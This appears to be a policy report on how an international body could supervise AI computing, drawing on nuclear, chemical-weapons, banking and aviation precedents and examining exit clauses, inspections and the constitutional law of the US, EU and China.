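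In December 2002 North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of the required notice in 1993. The other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Inspectors returned in July 2007 under a new deal, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009, a month before its second test. The IAEA has had no inspectors there since and relies mainly on satellite images.

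The three months' notice was meant to give other governments time to respond, but North Korea removed the monitoring before it announced its withdrawal. Other governments still had time because, for technical reasons, North Korea needed 45 months after withdrawing to conduct a nuclear test. They used much of that time to negotiate.

### Russia's suspension of New START

New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data. Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, though it would keep to the limits.

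New START had an exit clause much like Article X of the NPT but no clause on suspension. To suspend it lawfully under the Vienna Convention, Russia needed a serious American breach or another recognised ground. Russia cited Western support for Ukraine, and Washington called the suspension legally invalid. The United States then withheld its half-yearly data and, from June 2023, its notifications about missiles and launchers, describing these steps as lawful, reversible countermeasures.

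The United States and Russia could still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers from space, but they could no longer check how many warheads a missile carried. American officials declined to certify that Russia was complying, but judged that it had not gone far above the limits. The two countries could tolerate this uncertainty because new missiles take years to build and satellites can see much of the work.

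New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's limits for another year if Washington did the same, but says it received no answer (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). By October, the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* could find no treaty, tacit understanding or negotiation in New START's place, the first such gap since the 1970s. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war survive. Washington wants any new agreement to include China.

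### Iran's reduction in stages

Iran has never given notice of withdrawal under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it limited its uranium enrichment and accepted much more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required, and other states lifted sanctions in return. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. A year later, Iran began to drop its own commitments, citing paragraphs of the deal that it read as giving it the right to respond.

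On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped all the additional monitoring. It also stopped giving the IAEA early notice of new nuclear facilities. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, objected that the safeguards agreement required early notice, that Iran could not change the agreement alone, and that it had no procedure for suspending such provisions. His report is in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2021).

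Grossi had just negotiated a stopgap with Tehran. *Iran, IAEA Reach Monitoring Agreement* (Davenport, 2021) explains that recording would continue for three months, but Iran would keep the data, handing them over if it got sanctions relief and erasing them if it did not. Iran renewed the arrangement for a month in May, although the speaker of its parliament had said that the IAEA would lose any right to the footage, according to The Iran Primer. Arms Control Today's *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure* reported that by September Iran's refusal to let inspectors service the equipment was itself eroding the agency's knowledge. In December Iran had still not produced the footage from one camera at a centrifuge plant that had suffered an apparent attack in June.

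In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras and a device that measured enrichment continuously. It left about 40 cameras used under the older safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, gave Iran three to four weeks to restore the equipment before the loss became a "fatal blow". Iran did not restore it. The IAEA acknowledged in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it will never recover a full record of the centrifuges Iran made.

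IAEA inspectors could still enter Iran's enrichment plants and measure the uranium, because the safeguards agreement remained in force. The agency could therefore estimate that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, on 13 June 2025. It had measured all but 8 kilograms of this itself.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, hours after the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with it. In September, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on new inspection procedures. Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel attacked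 again on 28 February 2026.

The IAEA now knows very little about Iran's enrichment programme. Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to see it the next day but never did. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is. Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but they cannot show whether the uranium is still inside. In November 2026 Grossi told the board that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Days earlier, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors could not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently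 and Iran's conditions were met, the newspaper *Asharq Al-Awsat* reported.

Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, says a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran is right that normal inspections are impractical in bombed buildings, but thirteen of its declared facilities escaped damage in June 2025, and since the attacks of February 2026 inspectors have visited only those at Bushehr. A government asked to give an international AI supervisor a list of its data centres might worry that the list would help an attacker, because Iran had declared the plants that were bombed, although the attackers also had their own intelligence.

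The board's rules required it to report Iran's breach to the Security Council, but it put this off at five meetings to give Iran more time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It sent the report on 9 September 2026, after a vote of 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. Iran could still withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bills to do so are ready in its parliament and await a decision by the state's leaders, a senior lawmaker said in TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

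### Iraq, which had no right to leave

In April 1991, after a coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to accept inspections and long-term monitoring. Iraq accepted in writing, but its duty to comply came from the Council's power to bind UN members, and only the Council could end it. Iraq could not rely on the rule that a treaty imposed by unlawful force is void, because the Council had authorised the war.

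The UN inspectors in Iraq had more power than the IAEA has anywhere today, and could go to any site without warning. They oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. From 1994, cameras and sensors at many factories sent readings to a monitoring centre in Baghdad. Iraq still obstructed the inspectors for years, and on 31 October 1998 it ended cooperation. They left in December, just before four days of American and British bombing, and did not return until November 2002.

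During the four years when inspectors were absent from Iraq, foreign governments relied on assumptions about its weapons. Inspectors found no banned weapons stockpiles when they returned, but they left again in March 2003 ahead of an American-led invasion. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The monitoring had largely worked, but it no longer reassured foreign governments once it stopped.

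Iraq had also complained that the inspectors were spies. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in *The Washington Post* that American intelligence had, without the UN inspectors' knowledge, hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed the monitoring cameras' signals. A state that has to accept a supervisor's equipment and cannot leave has little protection against such abuse. A state that consented to supervision has some leverage, because it can threaten to withdraw its consent.

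### Why exit is harder to manage for AI

A right to leave keeps a supervised state in charge of its own decisions, but the other members must consider how much the state could do after it stops cooperating and before they respond. The limits in Iran's 2015 deal were meant to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A data centre, by contrast, can switch tasks within hours, because its operators need only load different software.

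At the speeds assumed earlier, the national data centre would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in seven hours. In the four weeks that Grossi allowed for restoring Iran's cameras, it could finish a run of almost 10^26 operations. Three months' notice would be enough time for three such runs. A state could also leave the regime, train a model, and keep a copy after rejoining. Inspectors who return to a uranium store can weigh what is there, but they cannot find every copy of a model.

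The comparison with a bomb can mislead, though, because a training run needs prepared data, tested code and skilled staff, and the resulting model may be no better than those that others already have. The middle-sized state, with about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips, could not transform the balance of power in a month. It would be far more serious if the United States or China left, because states that had held back would have lost time to a rival with much more computing power. An AI treaty therefore needs its strictest exit terms for its strongest members, which are also the most able to refuse them.

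### Notice periods and slower hardware

Three months' notice is too short for AI unless the limits and monitoring continue until the last day. A treaty could require twelve months' notice and a standstill, under which a departing state would have to stop large training runs at once but its hospitals could keep using AI to read scans. The state would still be free to leave after the notice period. But a government that felt threatened might ignore the standstill, as North Korea ignored its notice period. The clause would then mainly help the other members, who could treat the breach as a clear ground for suspending their own duties.

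Hardware can slow down a government that ignores the law. If the data centre's chips sat in groups of 128 with slow links between them, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, the state would have to buy and install a faster network before it could train a large model efficiently. That might take weeks or months, and suppliers might notice the orders. Of the designs considered here, this one restricts the state least, because no foreign official could stop the machines and the state could still rebuild its network. It will become less effective if developers learn to train well over slow links.

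### Automatic consequences

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, no country could veto the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to continue the sanctions relief, and any permanent member could veto that continuation. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* explains this procedure, known as snapback.

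Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. Only four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected the step as invalid, arguing mainly that the three European states had sided with the United States after it abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal (Security Council Report, 2025). Russia's foreign minister called Iran's acceptance of the clause on restoring sanctions in 2015 "a legal trap", according to Iran International's *Iran no longer bound by 2015 nuclear deal restrictions, Araghchi tells UN*. The sanctions did not bring inspectors back to Iran's damaged nuclear sites.

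The Iran nuclear deal's snapback of UN sanctions avoided the kind of delay seen at the IAEA's board, but it could not make governments apply sanctions they considered illegitimate. It was also one-sided, because the United States faced nothing comparable when it left the deal in 2018. An AI treaty could be fairer by automatically releasing smaller members from their limits if a great power left or stopped reporting.

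Whether a penalty leaves a state a real choice about leaving depends on what the state would lose. It could reasonably lose the access to shared models and new chips that came with membership. Taking away the chips it already has would be much harsher. Resolution 1887 encourages nuclear suppliers to reserve the right to demand their material and equipment back from a state that ends its safeguards agreement. A similar clause for AI chips could empty the national data centre. If hospitals and the army relied on that data centre, leaving would be almost impossible even though the treaty allowed it.

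### Equipment that stays in place

Monitoring cameras stay in a country only as long as its government allows them. Iran removed the cameras tied to the 2015 nuclear deal but kept those under its safeguards agreement, which suggests a modest protection for an AI regime. Basic measures, such as a chip register and electricity meters, could go in a separate agreement that would survive a dispute over stricter ones. The state would still be free to leave either agreement.

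A much stronger design would make the chips depend on the supervisors' equipment or on renewable licences, so that they stopped or slowed if the state left. This would reassure the other members, but a state that cannot leave without shutting down its hospitals' computing has a right to leave in name only. If the lock affected only large training runs, ordinary work could continue. But foreigners would still control part of the data centre after the state had lawfully left, which is hard to reconcile with a right of withdrawal.

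### Records in neutral hands

Under the 2021 arrangement, Iran held the only copy of the recordings, although it was the government under suspicion. A neutral country or organisation could instead have held them in encrypted form, with Iran keeping the key. Iran could still have refused to unlock the files, but it could not have erased them, and a later government might have released them. But Iran had a reason to keep the data itself, because it wanted to trade them for sanctions relief.

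For AI, the hashes that Cankaya and colleagues propose could do the same job while exposing much less, because the custodian would never hold the messages themselves. If the state later resumed cooperation, inspectors could ask for the messages that match the hashes and would know if it had altered or deleted any. Recording would have to continue throughout the dispute, because a forbidden run could take place during a gap of a few hours.

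Keeping a state's monitoring records abroad does little to restrict its choice to leave, but the state cannot take back what others have already learned from them. Stored electricity readings could help a rival work out when the state's army had been busiest, long after the state had given up its vote in the regime. The treaty would need to say who could open a former member's records and when they must be destroyed.

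## Would national constitutions and laws allow it?

A supervision treaty would bind governments, but private companies own most AI infrastructure. A government would need power under its own law to make a company admit an inspector, hand over readings or stop a training run. If it signed the treaty and then found that it lacked this power, it would be in breach, because under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty.

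The legal obstacles differ between the United States, the European Union and China. American law gives companies strong rights to object. In the EU, much depends on who is entitled to sign an agreement. In China, the government's control over outgoing data matters more than companies' rights.

### Treaty or executive agreement

The US Constitution lets the president make a treaty only with the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) describes the alternatives that presidents use more often. Ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress can approve a congressional-executive agreement. The president can make a sole executive agreement using only the powers of the office, for example to settle financial claims with another country.

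Presidents have usually put arms control agreements to the Senate as treaties, and the Senate has declared that it will consider militarily significant limits on American forces only in that form. Federal law, however, allows such limits either by treaty or by act of Congress, and Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms through legislation. Justice Department lawyers concluded in *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) that Congress could authorise the president to change an existing arms control treaty substantially without the Senate's separate consent.

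It is unclear whether a limit on training runs would count as a limit on armaments, though it probably would if it covered the Pentagon's own models. Courts may never settle the question. When opponents challenged the North American Free Trade Agreement for bypassing the treaty process, a federal appeals court declined to rule on whether it had to be a treaty, calling that a political question.

Congress would have to pass a law whichever form of agreement the president chose. Many treaty provisions bind the United States internationally, but American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a statute. A duty on companies to admit inspectors would almost certainly be one of these provisions. Both houses could approve the agreement and make it enforceable in a single act, without needing the votes of 67 senators. A president acting alone could do much less, perhaps only promise to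 share information that the government already lawfully collects.

The U.S. Supreme Court has left some doubt about how far Congress may go in carrying out a treaty. Federal prosecutors charged Carol Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention after she used toxic chemicals against her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) reports that the Court overturned the conviction because Congress had not clearly meant to reach local crimes. Three justices would have gone further and held that the treaty power did not cover her case. The majority left in place a 1920 precedent, *Missouri v. Holland*, in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if a treaty is valid "there can be no dispute about the validity of the statute" that carries it out, as quoted in The New York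 Times's report on Bond.

An AI law would hardly need the treaty power, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and large data centres sell computing across the country. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* notes that the prosecutors in Bond's case had given up the commerce argument. The case is more useful as a lesson in drafting, because it suggests that if Congress wanted its law to reach a university department with three eight-chip servers, it would have to say so clearly.

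### Searching a data centre

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. Los Angeles used to require hotel owners to show police their guest registers on demand or risk six months in jail. The US Supreme Court struck down this rule in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because owners could not take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. The required safeguard is light, since an official can issue an administrative subpoena (a written demand for records) without evidence of wrongdoing, as long as the business can contest it first.

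Liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards have less protection because of their long history of government oversight. Data centres have no such history. But the justices also pointed out that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public. A government that had just signed a treaty about the dangers of frontier AI could easily argue that large data centres pose such a risk, and it might win, but a supervisor could not count on that.

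A cloud company's customers have rights too. In 2019, police investigating a robbery in Virginia obtained from Google the locations of phones near the scene. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this was a search, even though Google held the records. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). The majority compared the records to emails and documents that people store with a company and still regard as their own. But WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) stresses that an older rule survives, under which people can lose protection for information they hand to a business, such as the phone numbers they dial.

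*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) had already applied that distinction to AI. On this account, the government could probably collect figures on how much computing a customer bought or used, but encrypted training data would keep its protection. *Chatrie* strengthens the conclusion about training data. The conclusion about usage figures may be less secure than it looks, because Kimpson's experiment showed that electric current can reveal whether a chip is training a model. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city's reading of household electricity meters every 15 minutes was a search, but a reasonable one because the city was not looking for crimes. A company has a weaker claim to privacy than a household, but much more frequent readings would invite the same argument that they are searches.

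Lu also sees a problem under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government may require companies to disclose plain facts, but requiring them to write software that decrypts customers' files would probably be compelled speech. A rule that the Commerce Department drafted in 2024 would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained models capable of aiding cyberattacks. Companies would have had to judge what a model could do, and Lu thinks such subjective assessments are more open to challenge than figures. A treaty that relied on counts of chips and computing operations would therefore be easier to defend legally than one that made companies certify how dangerous their customers' models were.

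### The 1998 chemical weapons law

The closest American model for AI inspections is the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which lets an international body's inspectors into private plants. Under the U.S. Code, the government must first ask the owner, who may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, officials need a warrant. For a routine inspection, the judge must issue one promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection and that the international body followed the rules in choosing it. For a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. Once a judge issues the warrant, refusing entry is illegal.

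An American judge could therefore block a challenge inspection, although the convention gives the inspected state no right to refuse one. The convention's drafters partly foresaw this and allowed the inspected state to take account of its constitutional rules on searches. They made no exception for national security, but Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten it.

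The Act has many smaller protections. No sample may leave the United States for analysis, and inspectors generally may not see research, pricing or personnel data. Most kinds of plant face at most one routine inspection a year. The text in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Legislation* also requires an FBI agent to accompany every team. It bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies, presumably so that an arms inspection does not become a search for other offences. Owners may help prepare the agreement that lists the areas, computers and records inspectors can examine.

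Similar rules in an AI law would allow inspectors to count chips. The ban on exporting samples would keep copied network traffic and model weights in the country, but a supervisor abroad could still receive a pass-or-fail result. A neutral test centre on American soil would also comply with the ban. A warrant with start and end dates would not cover sensors that run all year, so Congress would need another legal basis for them, such as a reporting duty or a licence condition for very large data centres. If the government permanently installed its own device in a private building, it might also owe the owner compensation, as the Supreme Court held in a 1982 case about cable television equipment. It could probably avoid paying by making the operator buy and own the sensors.

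The president's power to refuse inspections would do the most damage to an AI treaty. If military and commercial jobs ran in the same data centre, a president could close the whole site to inspectors, and other governments would soon claim the same right. A narrower law could let the president close only a separate military hall, and only after inspectors had checked its wiring.

### Paying for lost secrets

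The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and the US Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that AI companies depend heavily on this protection because copyright and patents rarely cover model weights. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI argued that a California law violates this protection by making developers publish general information about their training data. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any actual secret, and xAI appealed.

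Confidential inspection does less harm than publication, which destroys a trade secret completely, so an AI inspection law should be safer than the disclosure laws Musser discusses. But inspectors can still leak secrets. Under the 1998 Act, a company can sue the US government for secrets that inspectors took or revealed, and once the company has made a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. The government may then try to recover the money from an inspector's home country if the inspector acted on that country's behalf. Musser recommends similar compensation procedures, because the one disclosure law that a court threw out entirely for taking trade secrets had none. Compensation could be far higher for AI than for chemicals, since one stolen set of model weights might be worth billions of dollars.

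### Foreign rulings in American courts

An international body's finding does not automatically bind an American company. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the ruling bound the United States under international law but held that it did not bind Texas courts, because no statute gave it effect. Texas executed José Medellín that August. In 2006 a federal appeals court had similarly held that decisions made after ratification by members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, were not law that American courts could enforce.

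An AI agreement could face the same problem as the ozone case, because members would want to lower the limits on training runs as methods improved. Congress could require an American agency to consider each new limit or finding and then issue its own order. Giving the international body's decisions automatic legal force would be much riskier, since the Constitution reserves significant federal power for properly appointed federal officers.

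An order to switch machines off would raise the same difficulty. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close dangerous surface mines at once, provided the operator could get a prompt hearing afterwards. An American official who ordered a data centre to power down under a similar law would probably be acting lawfully. A shutdown signal sent from abroad, with no American official involved and no hearing, would probably not survive a court challenge.

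### Who can sign for Europe

The EU has only the powers its members have given it, under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union. Article 4 adds that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". A supervision treaty that covered both commercial and military computing would normally need signatures from the EU and its members, which gives many parliaments a chance to stop it. In October 2016 the regional parliament of Wallonia, in Belgium, held up the EU's trade agreement with Canada until it obtained assurances.

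An EU member state might not be free to sign such an agreement alone either. Where the EU has already legislated, as it has for general-purpose models in its AI Act, members can lose the right to make agreements with non-members that would affect the EU's rules. If the middle-sized state belonged to the EU, it could decide whether to let inspectors into the army's hall, but it might need the EU's agreement before accepting limits on companies' training runs.

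Governments cannot avoid EU law simply by invoking security. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applied to French rules requiring telecoms companies to keep customers' data for the intelligence services, because the rules placed duties on private companies. The company running a shared data centre would therefore keep its EU rights. But Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, so the army's computing records could stay secret.

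Electricity readings from the data centre could leave the EU fairly easily, because they contain nothing about identifiable people. Patients' scans would be harder to transfer, because the General Data Protection Regulation restricts sending personal data to international organisations as well as to foreign countries. In 2020 the Court of Justice struck down the EU's main arrangement for sending data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no effective remedy against American surveillance. A supervisor that received hospital data would probably have to give patients rights they could enforce against it. For other data, the EU's 2023 Data Act requires cloud companies to prevent access by foreign governments that would conflict with EU law, but it recognises foreign orders based on an international agreement. A supervision treaty could therefore provide a legal route to such data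 that a foreign government acting alone does not have.

Companies would also need to be able to challenge the supervisor's findings in a European court. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled an EU freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, whom a UN Security Council committee had listed as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The EU was only carrying out the UN's decision, but the Court annulled the freeze because Kadi had received neither a hearing nor effective judicial review. An AI panel would probably not get more deference than the Security Council did. The Court of Justice can also examine a draft treaty in advance. If it finds a conflict with EU law, the treaty cannot take effect until the parties change it or all the members revise the EU's treaties.

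### The Lisbon judgment

National constitutions set further limits. In June 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed Germany to ratify the Lisbon Treaty, which widened the EU's powers, but named areas in which member states must keep enough room for their own democratic decisions: criminal law, the use of force by police and soldiers, taxing and spending, social policy, and culturally sensitive matters such as schools and religion. The court also held that Germany may not give the EU authority to extend its own powers, and that Germany's parliament must keep the decision to send German soldiers into action abroad. The judges derived these limits from the principle of democracy, which Article 79(3) of the German constitution protects from amendment.

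A cap on training runs would fall well within these limits. Giving an international body the power to lower the cap without limit would be more doubtful. Germany's constitutional court required parliament to approve, usually by statute, certain steps that change the effect of the EU treaties without a new ratification. It made Germany rewrite a law on parliament's role before the country could ratify the Lisbon Treaty. The court would probably accept an AI treaty that fixed the range within which the body could set the cap, because parliament would approve that range when it approved the treaty.

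An off-switch that covered the army's planning system would affect the military area that the judges protected. Yet in 1984 the same court accepted American Pershing II missiles on German soil, even though the US president would decide whether to fire them. It did so because parliament had approved the NATO treaties. A government could make a reasonable case for a shutdown power if a statute defined exactly when the supervisor could use it and Germany could leave the treaty. It would struggle to defend an off-switch held by a rival outside any alliance.

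### Chinese law and official approval

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, ratifies treaties and important agreements. It also passes most statutes and interprets the constitution, and Chinese courts cannot strike down statutes. If the leadership wanted a supervision treaty, the Standing Committee could approve it and remove any conflicting law.

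Until then, a Chinese company would take a serious risk by giving data to a foreign supervisor. Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If a violation has serious consequences, the company faces a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and may lose its licence. A technical monitoring agency may be neither a judicial nor a law-enforcement body, but few companies would rely on that reading. Separate rules require a security assessment before "important data" leaves the country. The Cyberspace Administration, which summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip, carries out these assessments.

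The revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, is broader. It covers economic and scientific matters as well as defence, and officials decide what to classify. It also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked. Officials could classify a register of chips, or the electricity readings of a data centre shared with the army, and it would then be a crime to send them abroad without permission.

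All these laws let officials approve a transfer, and China has long admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants. But officials could withdraw an approval as easily as they gave it, and no independent court would hold them to the treaty. Other members would have to rely on what their instruments showed. The United States would pose a milder version of the same problem if its president could turn inspectors away.

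Chinese companies could do little to resist an order. A ministry could adopt the supervisor's finding as its own, and the Administrative Litigation Law bars lawsuits against acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. A hidden off-switch in foreign chips would break the Cybersecurity Law's ban on malicious programs in network products. A ratified treaty could authorise a disclosed off-switch, so the objection to it would be political rather than legal.

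### When a statute would be enough

The table gives the smallest legal change that would probably make each measure lawful for civilian computing.

| Measure | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send chip lists and electricity readings abroad | Statute | International agreement and EU legislation | Official approval |
| Send customers' data or models abroad | Statute with court review and payment for lost secrets | Agreement that gives people enforceable privacy rights | Official approval, after declassification if necessary |
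| Make a foreign finding bind a company directly | Probably a constitutional amendment | EU treaty change, unless European courts can review the finding | Ratification and a statute |
| Let a foreign body switch machines off directly | Probably a constitutional amendment | Agreement and statute with narrow triggers and court review | Ratification and a statute |

Amending the US Constitution normally requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, so no government would plan a treaty around an amendment. Some countries can amend theirs faster. In January 1999, France's Constitutional Council found that the treaty creating the International Criminal Court conflicted with the French constitution, partly because the court's prosecutor could carry out some investigations in France without French officials present. France amended its constitution within six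 months.

Most of these changes would be unnecessary if a national official accompanied the inspectors and turned the supervisor's finding into an order that the company could contest. But this would be slower. If a judge took two days to review a shutdown order, the national data centre could carry out almost seven training runs in that time at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations. To avoid this delay, a national official could follow the model of the American law on dangerous mines by stopping large training runs at once, leaving the hospitals' work running, and giving the company a hearing within days.

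## Could the international body supervise governments instead of data centres?

If only national officials could turn an international supervisor's findings into orders, the supervisor might as well leave the data centres to them and check how well they do the job. International bodies already supervise governments this way in banking and aviation. They write standards and grade each country's laws and regulators, and other countries and private firms then penalise countries with bad grades. For AI, such a body would need no search warrants, sensors or off-switch, and it would have no access to patients' scans. But it would have to judge how a country makes and enforces its laws, which can't be metered like a data centre's electricity use.

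### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering. The leaders of the G7 countries created it in 1989, when large amounts of cocaine money were entering banks. Trager points out that they needed only a short paragraph in a summit declaration, not a treaty. A year later FATF issued forty recommendations, including that banks should identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The recommendations have no legal force until a country writes them into its own law. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions (countries and territories with their own financial laws) have committed to its standards.

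RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026) describes how governments check each other through "mutual evaluations". Officials from several countries read a country's laws, then visit its ministries, police and financial supervisors and talk to some banks. They grade whether the law includes each recommendation and, separately, whether the system works in practice. A country that does badly gets time to improve. If it doesn't, FATF may put it on the "grey list" with an agreed plan of reforms or, in the worst cases, on the "black list". In June 2026 FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list, removed Namibia and Algeria, and kept Iran on the black list, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

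FATF cannot fine anyone, but it asks its members to apply extra checks to payments involving blacklisted countries. Most of the remaining pressure comes from banks. Trager explains that a bank that mishandles a high-risk customer can face billions of dollars in fines and lose the partners it needs for dollar payments. Many banks therefore avoid blacklisted countries altogether and make business more expensive for countries on the grey list.

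Economists disagree about how much the grey list hurts. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that a listed country's capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP on average. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found in records of international bank payments that the number of payments arriving from abroad fell by up to 10%. *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (Kudrle, 2009), which studied earlier lists, found no large or consistent effect on banks' investment. Countries are often listed when investors already have other reasons to leave, so the highest estimate may overstate the harm.

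Governments nevertheless behave as if the lists matter. Julia Morse, in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021), found that listed countries passed laws against terrorist financing faster than others. FATF can also move quickly. Trager notes that it adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, whereas members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 27 months to add the Novichok agents to the treaty's schedules.

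### Aviation audits and the largest banks

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working licensing system. The 1944 Chicago Convention obliges each state to recognise the others' certificates for aircraft and pilots if they meet the minimum standards, so every state has a reason to care how well the others regulate. In 2015 auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's aviation authority, and ICAO issued a warning that it did not lift until October 2017. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, though no foreign official grounded a Thai aircraft.

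The convention also lets a state that cannot meet a standard opt out of it by notifying ICAO of the difference. Other states may then refuse its certificates. The opt-out preserves the state's legal freedom, but it has little practical value if the state's airlines cannot land abroad.

In banking, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on how much capital banks should hold to absorb losses. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments added stricter rules for about thirty global systemically important banks, whose failure could bring down others. Supervisors choose these banks using a score based on their size, links to other banks, complexity, cross-border business and how hard they would be to replace. The chosen banks must hold extra capital, accept closer supervision and plan how they could fail in an orderly way, but their national supervisors enforce these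 rules.

Members of the Basel Committee also grade each other's rules, but their grades have far less effect than FATF's. In 2014 reviewers judged the European Union's version of the capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU faced no penalty. A poor grade harms a country only if others can stop dealing with it, and no bank could realistically stop dealing with Europe.

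### Certification, a stability body and a narrow core

Proposals to copy these bodies for AI began in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) recalled that ICAO had been one of the suggested models and that the search for a single institution had faded within a year. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) set out the most detailed of these early plans, in which an International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions and leave individual companies to their national regulators. States that feared leaks would keep foreign officials away from their AI companies, while states without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

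To enforce certification, members would ban imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips. Trager and colleagues also suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. Normally each state hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing an offender. Under this rule, a state that wanted to spare the offender would have to break its own law and risk losing its certificate.

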